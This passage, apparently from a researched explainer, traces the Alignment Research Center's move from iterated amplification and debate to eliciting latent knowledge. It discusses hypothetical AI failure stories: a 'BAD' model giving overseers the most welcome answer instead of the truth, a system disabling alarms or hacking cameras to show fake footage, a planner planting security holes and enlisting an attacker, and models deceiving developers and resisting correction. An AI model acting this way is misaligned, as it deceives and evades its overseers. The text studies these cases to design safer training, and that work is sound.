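# How the Alignment Research Center turned from amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

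## Iterated amplification and what it was meant to do

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as their users intend. Most of its practical methods rely on human judgement. People show a model what to do or say which of two outputs they prefer, and training adjusts the model to match. Iterated amplification is a proposal for extending those methods to tasks that nobody can judge unaided. Its author, Paul Christiano, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team aligning language models, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December, ARC's first report instead treated getting a model to report what it knows as the central problem.

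### Where human feedback runs out

Training requires a signal that shows which behaviour is better. In the board game Go, a program can provide it by using the rules to check who won. Few useful tasks can be checked this way, so people provide the signal instead, by labelling images, steering a robot by hand, or choosing the better of two answers. These methods depend on the person being able to tell a good output from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can't do this work or take in enough of it to grade a machine that does.

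Training a model on real outcomes can be too slow. If the model is learning to compare two designs for a city's transit system, each new data point would arrive about ten years late. The usual shortcut is a measure that is quick to collect and roughly tracks the real aim, but it becomes less reliable the harder a system optimises for it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises the ratings may end up faking good results or manipulating the raters.

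Imitation avoids much of this risk because a model that copies an expert stays close to things people already do, but the model also stays at roughly the expert's level. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), starts from that trade-off. Cotra asks how one could build an aligned system far more capable than the best people if the only models anyone knows how to align are narrow imitators of people. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot judge unaided.

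### One round of amplification

Christiano's answer was to let the human use the model under training as an assistant. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example in which a person has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, with help from a question-answering model. The model answers "I don't know" when asked directly. So the person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the same weak model together answer a question that the model could not answer alone.

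The 2018 paper turns this into a training procedure. Write $H$ for the human and $X$ for the current model; $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the human working with several copies of the model. A round goes like this:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and writes a subquestion $Q_1$ whose answer would help.
2. A copy of $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. $H$ reads it and writes the next subquestion, up to a fixed number $k$.
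3. $H$ combines the subanswers into an answer $A$ to the original question.
4. $X$ trains on many such pairs $(Q, A)$ until it produces the combined answer directly, with no subquestions. This step is distillation: a fast model learns to reproduce what a slow team worked out.
5. The improved $X$ becomes the assistant for the next round.

At the start $X$ outputs nonsense, so $H$ ignores it and answers whatever $H$ can answer alone. $X$ learns to copy these easy answers. $H$ can then use $X$'s help to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers too. To reduce the human's workload, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate $H$ and used that model to generate the training data for $X$.

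Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network suggests moves, a slow tree search uses the suggestions to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. An important difference is that a transit plan, unlike a game of Go, has no score. In amplification, a good answer is defined only by how the human splits the question and weighs the pieces, including any value judgements.

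### Counting the calls on a long report

Suppose a human reviewer is asked for the largest risks in carrying out the design described in a hundred-page document, but can read only one page carefully. The reviewer divides the question into ten questions about ten-page sections, then divides each of those into ten questions about single pages.

| Depth | What each question covers | Questions at this depth | Running total |
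|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the whole document | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a ten-page section | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | a single page | 100 | 111 |

With $k$ subquestions per question and $d$ levels of division, the total number of questions is $1 + k + \dots + k^d = (k^{d+1}-1)/(k-1)$. A thousand-page document adds one level and brings the total to 1,111 (with $k = 10$ and $d = 3$). Christiano acknowledged in 2016 that running repeated amplification in full takes an exponential amount of computation, which distillation is meant to avoid.

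With a distillation step between levels, no amplified answer takes more than ten calls. In the first round, the reviewer answers one-page questions unaided, and $X$ learns to answer them. In the second, the reviewer assesses a ten-page section by asking $X$ ten page-sized questions and combining the answers, and $X$ learns to assess a section in a single call. In the third, the reviewer assesses the whole document by asking ten section-sized questions, and $X$ learns to do that in a single call too. Training needs many examples at every stage, and each amplified example takes its own ten calls, so the saving depends on the model applying what it learnt from one document to the next.

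The finished model need not work through the document as the reviewer did. Christiano and colleagues see the division into subquestions as a temporary aid to training, and expect $X$ to find shortcuts that solve the problem as a whole. They consider this a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient.

If distillation were perfect and the rounds went on without limit, $X$ would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses HCH to judge the version of amplification in which $X$ learns by imitation, because its training target is good only if that tree of people would give good answers.

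### What the scheme promised

The hope was that each step would preserve alignment, by an argument similar to mathematical induction. Suppose the first model imitates a careful person and is aligned. A person directing several copies of it should then be aligned too, because each copy does only what a human assistant would do. A model that narrowly imitates this team should also be aligned, and can serve as the assistant in the next round. The overseer is a person plus several copies of the current model, so it also stays slightly more capable than the model it trains.

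Cotra lists the conditions for this to work, none of which had been established by 2018. Distillation must not lose anything important that the human values, and neither distillation nor amplification may introduce new aims. At least some human experts must also be able to keep improving their results without limit by delegating, given enough time and memory.

Christiano also wanted safety to require few extra resources. He measured proposals against an unaligned benchmark, the model that developers would train if they ignored alignment. One such benchmark was a planner that searches long sequences of actions, predicts what the system would observe after each, and picks the sequence that people would score highest. A safe method is competitive if it needs only slightly more resources than the benchmark and performs about as well. The further it falls short, the more pressure everyone faces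 to abandon it, and a cautious developer cannot make the others wait. Ideally, the share of resources that goes to alignment would shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful.

Amplification looked good on running costs because it produces an ordinary trained model, though one trained in an unusual way. Cotra left open how much the training would cost. Hubinger separates these concerns into performance competitiveness (whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for) and training competitiveness (whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead).

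Christiano and colleagues gathered some early evidence on training by trying the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a permutation $\sigma$ of up to 64 items and must say where item $x$ ends up after the permutation has acted $n$ times. The puzzle can be split because $\sigma^{2m}(x) = \sigma^m(\sigma^m(x))$, with one extra application when $n$ is odd. Five halvings reduce any $n$ up to 63 to a single application, which the model can look up. On all five puzzles, amplification learnt almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model, but the researchers reused each answer about ten times in training, so the total computation per question only roughly doubled. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved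 examples.

But a hand-written program played the human's part in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break interesting real tasks into smaller ones.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came closer to that question. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. They split novels into chunks, had a model summarise each chunk, then had it summarise the joined summaries, and so on to a depth of three. The first joined summary typically drew on 10 to 13 chunks. Human labellers wrote or compared summaries one step at a time, without reading the book; reading the whole book would have cost more than fifty times as much per data point. The model's summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of the books. Many left out important details or missed the wider context.

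This is much the same tree as in the worked example, but applied to real text. Here a fixed rule split the text, so no human had to think of good subquestions, and the finished model still ran the whole tree for every new book. The experiment supports the claim that people can supervise the pieces of a task without having taken in the whole. It did not try the final distillation, in which one fast call replaces the tree.

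### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Two other proposals from 2018 also rely on breaking hard judgements into easy ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for their answers before a human judge, who follows a single line of argument down to a point simple enough to settle. Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

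*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate a harder one. For instance, they might summarise the plot and check the grammar of a novel that another model has written. The paper classes the method as a form of iterated amplification and leaves open whether small mistakes by the assisting models grow into larger ones as the process is repeated on harder tasks.

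### Outer and inner alignment

All these schemes aim at a better training signal, which is only part of what alignment requires. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divided the problem into outer and inner alignment, and much later work adopted this division. Outer alignment is the match between the objective developers train for and the goal they have in mind. If the trained model itself searches for outputs that score well by some internal objective, inner alignment is the match between that objective and the one developers trained for.

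They illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical scores. The two agents behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, so outer alignment held, but the agent that goes to the red objects has learnt the wrong objective.

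Amplification is mainly a proposal for outer alignment, because it gives the model something better to imitate. Inner alignment becomes a concern at distillation, because $X$ is trained to match the amplified team's answers on the training questions but may behave differently on others. Hubinger therefore pairs amplification with regular inspections, in which a person assisted by an earlier version of the model checks the new one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, partly by using tools to examine its internal workings. Hubinger notes that even an overseer stronger than the model might fail at this if hiding deception turns out to be easier than finding it.

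## What amplified overseers could not find out

Amplification aims to keep the overseer more capable than the model it trains, but a more capable overseer can still lack information that the model has. If a model chooses an output for a reason that never occurs to its overseer, the overseer's score will miss whatever depends on that reason. Christiano and a few colleagues kept running into this problem between 2016 and 2020. It began as a practical problem of grading, but by the end Christiano thought it might be the central difficulty of alignment.

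### Grading an essay without reading the library

In 2016 Christiano called the problem "informed oversight". An agent $A$ produces an output $y$, an overseer $B$ gives it a score $B(y)$, and training pushes $A$ towards outputs that score well. But the people running the training care about the output's real worth, $U(y)$. According to *Informed oversight*, an entry on the alignment explainer site Arbital, maximising the score amounts to maximising the worth if $B(y)$ is an "efficient" estimate relative to $A$. Roughly, this means that $A$ cannot predict $B$'s errors. If $A$ can predict an error, training rewards $A$ for exploiting it.

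Christiano's example was plagiarism. $A$ has to write an original critical essay using the books in a library, and $B$ has time to open only a few of them. If $A$ copies from a book that $B$ never opens, $B$ sees a good essay and scores it highly. $B$ could make this mistake even as a much better critic than $A$, because the fault lies in how $A$ produced the essay.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed a fix based on Jeremy Bentham's view that the less certain a punishment is, the heavier it must be. $B$ opens a few books at random, and $A$ is fined if the source is among them. The smaller the chance of getting caught, the larger the fine. Suppose an essay that passes earns 1 point and $B$ opens 10 books out of 10,000, so the chance $p$ of finding the source is 1 in 1,000. A plagiarised essay then earns $(1-p) - pF$ points on average, where $F$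 is the fine. If the fine is above $(1-p)/p = 999$ points, $A$ loses points on average by copying.

Saunders also saw problems with this scheme. An honest writer can't be sure that no book in the library happens to resemble the new essay. Such large fines give the writer a reason to avoid popular subjects and discuss an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare. The scheme also needs a list that certainly contains the incriminating evidence, as the library contains the source. For other kinds of hidden information, it is much less clear what belongs on the list. Saunders considered using every possible text up to some length, but a few of those might persuade $B$ to treat safe outputs as forbidden.

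Another idea was to reward $A$ for informative explanations on top of the ordinary score. Saunders wrote in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this runs into trouble when a good explanation would lower the score. An agent that picks both the output and the explanation may also start to pick outputs because there is a lot to explain about them. Some facts also have no short explanation. Arbital's example is a cat picture that may carry a hidden message. Decoding the message proves that it is there, but there is no comparable way to prove that a picture has no message, so $B$ has to give all cat pictures the same score.

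Christiano objected that rejecting every action the overseer doesn't understand would make the method uncompetitive. A model can learn from experience that some actions work well even when working out why would be very hard, and an agent that may never take such actions will lose to one that may. If the overseer instead approves anything that has turned out well so far, it is back to judging by appearances. Christiano gave the example of an AI system that protects its owner from attack and earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of one, which means it can earn the same reward by disabling the alarms.

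The model can know things its amplified overseer doesn't, because training adjusts its parameters to fit a great deal of data and it picks up regularities that nobody has put into words. The overseer can look through the same data, but a team of people splitting questions into subquestions won't necessarily find the same regularities. Christiano wrote that amplification needed an overseer more capable in the strong sense of "knowing every particular thing the agent knows". An overseer could meet that standard without fully understanding the model. He gave linear regression as an example. Fitting a line by computer is far easier than designing one by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

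### Universality

By January 2019 Christiano had turned this demand into a definition, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He asked whether HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting one another, could understand everything that any slightly smaller computation understands. He believed that the alignment of amplification largely depended on the answer.

The definition compares a question-answering system $A$ with a computation $C$. An observer can find out what $A$ believes by asking it. But $C$ might be a chess program or an image classifier that answers no questions in English, so the observer has to interpret its behaviour. An observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can work out from its move what it must "believe" about the position. Under other assumptions, the observer would attribute different beliefs to it. Christiano did not choose among these interpretations,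 and instead required $A$ to be better informed than $C$ under every reasonable one.

"Better informed" can't mean closer to the truth on every question. Even learning a true fact shifts some estimates the wrong way: someone who hears that the morning is cloudy will expect rain on some days that stay dry. Christiano asked instead whom a third party should trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the third party's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for those of $A$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those ascribed to $C$. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

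$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

Suppose $X$ is 1 if a bridge will stand and 0 if it will fall, and the third party learns that $A$ puts the chance that it will stand at 90% and $C$ puts it at 30%. If $A$ dominates, the third party should settle on 90%, because $A$'s estimate already accounts for anything useful that $C$ noticed.

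No fixed $A$ can dominate every computation, since there are always more sophisticated ones. Christiano therefore let the overseer, written $A[C]$, become more powerful along with the computation $C$ it oversees. He called the family of overseers "ascription universal" if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$. Ideally, $A[C]$ would be only slightly more powerful than $C$. Such an overseer would be hard to trick. For example, if $C$ proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, $A[C]$ would know about the backdoor.

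It was much harder to say whether HCH has this property. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagined searching through many programs, keeping one that predicts past data well, and using it on new questions. If that program reasons by deduction from axioms, people can follow its steps, see how well the axioms explain the data, and come to believe the axioms too. But suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but only in terms of atoms. HCH would have to search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect the atoms to facts about people, and hope that the right one explains the data best.

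A stranger program in the same discussion forecasts the stock market with a matrix, a square table of numbers. It finds the matrix with the largest determinant among those that meet certain constraints, then takes its forecast from a single entry. The other entries correspond to beliefs about the world, but nothing in the program states what those beliefs are about. Christiano could explain why this method should work, but other good methods might have no comprehensible justification, or one much longer than the method itself. A universal overseer would have to learn to interpret and trust such a matrix from the method's record of success alone. Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated statistical reasoner could probably do this, but he called the discussion speculative and remained most worried about opaque computations that "just work".

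The definition was also unfinished, because Christiano never specified which interpretations count as reasonable. Universality also depends on who is judging. A debate judged by Alice isn't universal from Christiano's point of view unless Alice knows everything he knows. A proof about HCH would have covered only the ideal case. Real systems replace the perfect tree with trained models, and Christiano thought none of the proposed practical versions would be universal without some further mechanism.

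### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments on debate exposed another limit. Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate is closely related to amplification. Researchers had hoped that either method could establish the conclusion of an enormous tree of reasoning while people looked at only a small part of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had given this hope some support by proving that, if debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

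In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates in which people took the debaters' places. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics problem and the other for a wrong one, before a judge who knew little physics. The first judges they recruited did poor work, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

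The debate rules also needed work, because dishonest debaters would use an ambiguous phrase early on and decide later what they had meant by it. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved at the time of the original statement and had no knowledge of the later debate. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point played the copy.

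One tactic still worked after all the changes. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that contained a fatal error, without either debater knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

A dishonest debater can rest a false claim on a subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then defend the subclaim in the same way, and so on. In the purest version, the debater supports a false claim $F$ with two statements, "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$", where, as far as anyone can tell, $A$ is equally likely to be true or false. Exactly one of the two statements is false. Splitting each statement similarly gives four, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only object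 that each step has a small chance of being mistaken.

A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. The honest debater says that the number is composite, citing a reliable test and offering a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of those two claims must be false, but a debater who could always say which one could factor the number. The dishonest debater also insists that the proof about the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

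Barnes and Christiano admit that this example wouldn't fool an attentive judge, since the two arguments look so different. The physics problems were worse, because as far as they could tell, every question they had studied allowed obfuscated arguments that a judge couldn't reliably recognize. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. They partly wrote out two, and each already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

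The researchers gave worked examples but no win rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that an expert may be unable to explain why they are suspicious. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy, but be unable to give any further reason to a judge who lacks that experience.

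*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) traces the problem to computations that are short in the form an AI system uses but impossibly long when spelled out in steps a human can judge. Debate was supposed to avoid this by following a single path through the long version. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this works only for arguments small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. In the terms of complexity theory, debaters with realistic computing power fall far short of the original hope, because they can settle only problems in a class called MA, where one party writes out a proof of manageable length and the judge checks it.

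According to the discussion under the post, amplification has its own version of this problem, in which a question is broken into a tree of subquestions and the model can't answer some of them. Overseers can't always tell such a tree from a sound one without expanding all of it, and distillation was meant to avoid that work.

Barnes and Christiano had by then described their ultimate goal as a way to "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". They supposed that knowledge broadly comes from either reasoning step by step or generalising from data. Debate could check only the reasoning, so for knowledge from data they were looking at other ideas, including an early form of imitative generalization, in which people search for better background beliefs and then use them to answer questions.

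### Alice's thoughts

Christiano had already set out the problem of knowledge from data in June 2020, under the name "inaccessible information". Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing each prediction with what she does say. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but that does not enable it to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The developers can't train it to answer that question in the same way, because they have no correct answers to compare with. They can learn about the model's picture only indirectly, for instance by asking it what Alice would say in various situations.

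Direct checking is one of two ways that information becomes accessible under Christiano's definition. People verify a claim using other information they already have, and one opportunity to do so during all of training is enough. Experiments let people check more, because they can test what Alice would do under any conditions they can create.

The other way is transfer. The simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly may also answer some others correctly. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day might also predict the next year, especially if it works by simulating physics, because it can run the same simulation for longer. Christiano considered this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-range forecasts were accessible. Transfer looked less likely to work for Alice's thoughts, because describing them in words would take extra machinery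 that a model does not need if it only predicts speech. Information is inaccessible if checking and transfer cannot reach it, even in combination.

The same gap appears wherever people care about facts they can't observe directly. A customer can read a bank statement and still not know how much money is in the account. A user can easily check what a computer screen shows, but an intruder who controls the computer also controls what appears on the screen.

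*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) imagines a world that has invented machine learning but hasn't discovered the law of gravity. Its people train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model's predictions are excellent. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the model to add an explanation. They can't grade the explanation against a law they don't know. They can grade it for brevity and plausibility, but this will train the model to give brief and plausible explanations that aren't necessarily correct.

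Flint assumes that the model has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics. A reader doubted this, because ancient people could predict the positions of stars without it. More generally, accurate predictions alone don't establish that a model has the knowledge people are looking for, and nobody can elicit knowledge it doesn't have.

### A model that gives the most welcome answer

Suppose developers try to train for honest answers anyway. They write a loss function $L(x,y)$ that penalizes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ if it is wrong, when they can check, or if it is implausible or inconsistent, when they can't. If a model $M$ answers only checkable questions, the developers hope for a related model, $M^*$, that uses everything $M$ has learnt and also states what $M$ has inferred about Alice.

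They can easily tell $M$ from $M^*$, because $M$ won't produce a coherent story about Alice's feelings. Christiano's worry was another model, which he called BAD. It replaces every question with a different one: which answer will make the person training me happiest? In symbols, $\text{BAD}(x) = \arg\min_y L(x,y)$, so that for every question

$$L(x, \text{BAD}(x)) \le L(x, M^*(x)).$$

This holds only if the model can predict the penalty accurately. A capable model can learn to do this because the developers compute the penalty from things they can observe, which makes it accessible information.

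When asked whether Alice is happy, $M^*$ reports what it has worked out about her state of mind, while BAD gives whichever answer people will find most believable. Where the developers can check, BAD answers truthfully, because the truth scores best there. A weak model would be poor at guessing what people will believe, so $M^*$ might score better at first. Christiano expected BAD to do at least as well by the time models reach human level. BAD does better if the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to people. The two models tie if the developers make no mistakes, and the developers may then have little control over which one they get. BAD may also be simpler, because it needs only a rule for substituting one question for another. ARC's 2021 report built its main example, an imaginary vault called SmartVault, around the same two possibilities.

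Christiano looked for weak points in BAD. It seems to waste effort, since it works out what is true before working out what to say. A penalty on computation might therefore favour honest models, but it would have to replace the usual preference for simple models, and Christiano thought giving that up would hurt competitiveness. Developers might learn enough about a model's inner workings to tell honest models from BAD, or have each version of a model check the next to try to catch the change from straightforward to strategic answers. They might also keep the model ignorant of how they train it. Christiano distrusted this as "security by obscurity", because it would fail as models came to understand their own situation. Christiano saw no obvious way forward, but enough possible approaches to make the problem exciting to work on.

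### Danger needs less than flourishing

This missed opportunity becomes a risk if other AI systems can act on knowledge that people can't access. Christiano asked readers to picture a company run entirely by A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product on some easily measured number. Because the company would use up everything it couldn't measure, its code would become unmaintainable, its customers' goodwill would run out and its research would stop. Competitors who looked at the whole situation would overtake it. Christiano feared that people who rely on measures they can check would lose to AI systems in the same way.

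The competition also favours systems that seek influence. To get what they want from AI, people need access to one particular quantity, how much a plan contributes to human flourishing. A system that seeks influence also needs a long-term goal, but almost any will do, as long as resources help to achieve it. For example, "total reward over the next 50 years" might become accessible by transfer from "total reward over the next 50 minutes". If that fails, the model may be able to predict some other quantity that happens to fit how it represents the world. Rohin Shah summarised the argument that June in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and quoted this asymmetry as the key point.

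The asymmetry makes flourishing a harder target than some arbitrary goal. It is not evidence that anyone will build a system with a long-term goal, on purpose or by accident. Christiano left that question to a separate discussion.

### What remained for amplification

If nobody in the amplified team can work out an answer and no copy of the model has learnt to give it, no way of dividing the question will produce it, and the distilled model will never learn it. A model trained directly to make predictions may still learn the relevant regularity. Christiano therefore expected that "we will eventually run into some inaccessible knowledge that is never produced by amplification", and did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution on its own.

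A reader asked what such knowledge might be. Christiano gave the example of a system that tells its users which action will leave them best placed to flourish in the long term. In a sense, the only fact it needs is how well each action does that. But judging this requires knowing which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, whether someone is manipulating the user, and so on. Some of this knowledge may depend on internal features of a model that are supported only by having worked in the past.

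The same reader asked whether Christiano had become more pessimistic. "This post doesn't reflect me becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification or alignment overall," Christiano replied. Christiano wanted to pin down the hard cases for amplification, which were probably hard for other approaches too. In mid-2020, Christiano still rated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". It dealt with the most obvious gaps between people and the models they train, such as speed and experience, which made the remaining difficulty easier to see. Christiano also saw a significant chance that the final solution would look totally different and make most of the details of amplification obsolete.

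### Objections and replies

Hubinger questioned the idea of transfer because the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right could be BAD, in which case its other answers may be false or misleading. Christiano clarified that the weight of Neptune counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly, so a model that puts it at 100 kilograms does not make it accessible. Hubinger answered that this doesn't help much in practice, because people who can't tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one have to treat everything they obtain this way as suspect. That seems right, and it leaves an overseer in a worse position than the definition suggests, because without a separate guarantee that a model generalises honestly, the overseer can rely only on what it can check.

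Shah was more hopeful about transfer, but found the whole idea "deceptively hard to reason about". People seem to go on reasoning well when they think about something for longer, and AI systems may well inherit this ability. In that case the main danger is that a system applies good reasoning to the wrong goal. Shah's point helps most with questions that resemble checkable ones but take longer to answer, such as long-range forecasts, and less with Alice's thoughts, which still need to be translated into words.

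Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted the problem but doubted that it has the kind of solution Christiano wanted. Amplification by imitation finds ways to achieve human goals indirectly, through what people would come up with if they thought for a certain time, while a system designed to make paperclips can apply everything it knows directly to making them. Kosoy thought it likely that safety and performance inherently conflict, so that any method for unlocking inaccessible information would bring a new weakness or drawback. If Kosoy is right, no safe method can fully match the unaligned benchmark. Kosoy hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman systems are in use and dangerous unaligned ones are not, long enough to set up defences. But developers of unaligned systems would have to hold back, or others would have to stop them, and Christiano had wanted a method that didn't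 depend on this.

Flint concluded that developers should rely less on blind search. In machine learning, they define a large space of possible programs and a test, then search for a program that passes. Flint compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of all shapes and a separate department only scores them. Engineers build aeroplanes and microwave ovens by understanding how the parts work, and Flint argued that only a similar understanding of a model could establish that it is honest.

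Christiano called this a great summary but replied that in AI, search was far outperforming design, and there was no record of competitive designs to learn from. Other readers doubted that design would solve the problem. Even if engineers understand every part of a learning system when they switch it on, it will change once it has read a book, and nobody designed what it has learnt. One reader who worked on hand-written learning algorithms reported that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem there. Christiano thought design might catch up if AI systems did the designing, and was willing to fall back on it if search came to look hopeless. Until then, Christiano saw the job as "preparing for the worst" where search was concerned.

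## The founding of the Alignment Research Center and its worst-case method

In 2021, Christiano began working full-time on preparing for the worst case. He left OpenAI at the end of January, after joining in 2017, and spent the next few months planning, doing some theoretical research and taking time off. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Alignment Research Center* dates his announcement of ARC to 27 April. He described it as a non-profit for alignment research, and at first he was its only staff member.

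### Reasons for the move

Christiano wrote in the announcement that he wanted to build a small team working on theory. He saw a good chance that this work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI companies would adopt the improvements. He also expected to implement the resulting techniques, help companies use them, and work on forecasting and strategy. According to the EA Forum entry, ARC had received just over $260,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as of July 2022, a modest sum by the standards of AI research.

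The announcement doesn't explain why Christiano left OpenAI, but his remarks about the company that year were friendly. In a public *AMA* scheduled for 30 April and 1 May, someone asked whether people interested in alignment should still apply to OpenAI, and he answered that it seemed a good place to go. He had spent a lot of time there largely to get a team started on aligning the best current models, and that team continued under Jan Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modeling. Christiano thought such teams would be useful however hard alignment proved to be. He reasoned that if it is fairly easy, the main danger is that people do a poor job under pressure, and if it is hard, somebody still has to test the new ideas and put them into practice.

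After ARC was founded, an admirer of Christiano's work described his proposals as a chain in which each scheme fails and gives way to the next, with ARC's first report as the latest link. That is a fair account of how the ideas developed, but Christiano rejected it as an account of his career. He wrote that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help applied work get going, and was now returning to it "for a variety of reasons", which he did not list. He denied that he was returning because he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready, so his account does not support reading ARC's founding as a verdict on amplification.

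Christiano's doubts about amplification predated the move. He thought someone had always been able to tell a story about how it might fail, but until the middle of 2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. He also said that his 2020 discussion of inaccessible information covered much the same hard cases as his work on universality a year and a half earlier, and was meant to explain them better. The clearest change in 2021 was in his daily work. He told Filan in the interview published that December that he had mostly written code until about a year before, and "now I just stare at whiteboards".

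### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

Christiano had published an account of his research method in March, a month before he announced ARC. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this may depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out.

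His research therefore alternated between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned model and trying to think of a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned one. He rejected the algorithm if he found even one such story, or one in which the algorithm stayed safe but couldn't compete with the unaligned benchmark. He then revised the algorithm or looked for a new one, and started again.

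Christiano's first example was a version of the benchmark planner that predicts camera footage for people to rate. Suppose its model predicts the world better than the raters can. Some plans then give the system influence in ways that the model predicts but the raters can't see. The system can use that influence to hack the cameras and show fake footage. This footage may look far better than any future the system could bring about, so the search for well-rated videos will favour it.

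Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. He made the story more specific to check that it was consistent. In the more specific version, developers ask the system to design a new computing cluster. The system sets some configuration files so that they leave a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the cluster's benchmarks. Christiano would have dropped the story if adding details like these had exposed a contradiction. He found none, so he moved on to amplification, which failed the same test because of inaccessible information.

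In the interview with Filan, Christiano described how he usually sketches such a story on the whiteboard. He writes a few lines of pseudocode for the program that the neural network might have learnt, often with question marks for the gaps, and adds a simple imaginary world in which that program does well. He also needs an assumption about gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. A common one is that it finds the simplest program that reaches a given score. He then reduces the story to the fewest parts that still end in disaster, and looks for an algorithm that handles that one case. Most of these algorithms consist of a new objective for gradient descent to minimise and a description of the good program that it should find instead of the bad one.

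### Why the hardest problems accumulate

A reader of the March account recognised this as a counterexample-guided search, a technique that computer scientists use to write and verify programs automatically. The researcher is looking for an algorithm $A$ that works in every plausible world $w$:

$$\exists A \;\; \forall w : \; \text{Works}(A, w).$$

Nobody can check every world, so the search keeps a short list $W$ of worlds that have broken earlier proposals:

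1. Find an algorithm $A$ that works in every world on the list $W$.
2. Look for a plausible world $w$ in which $A$ fails.
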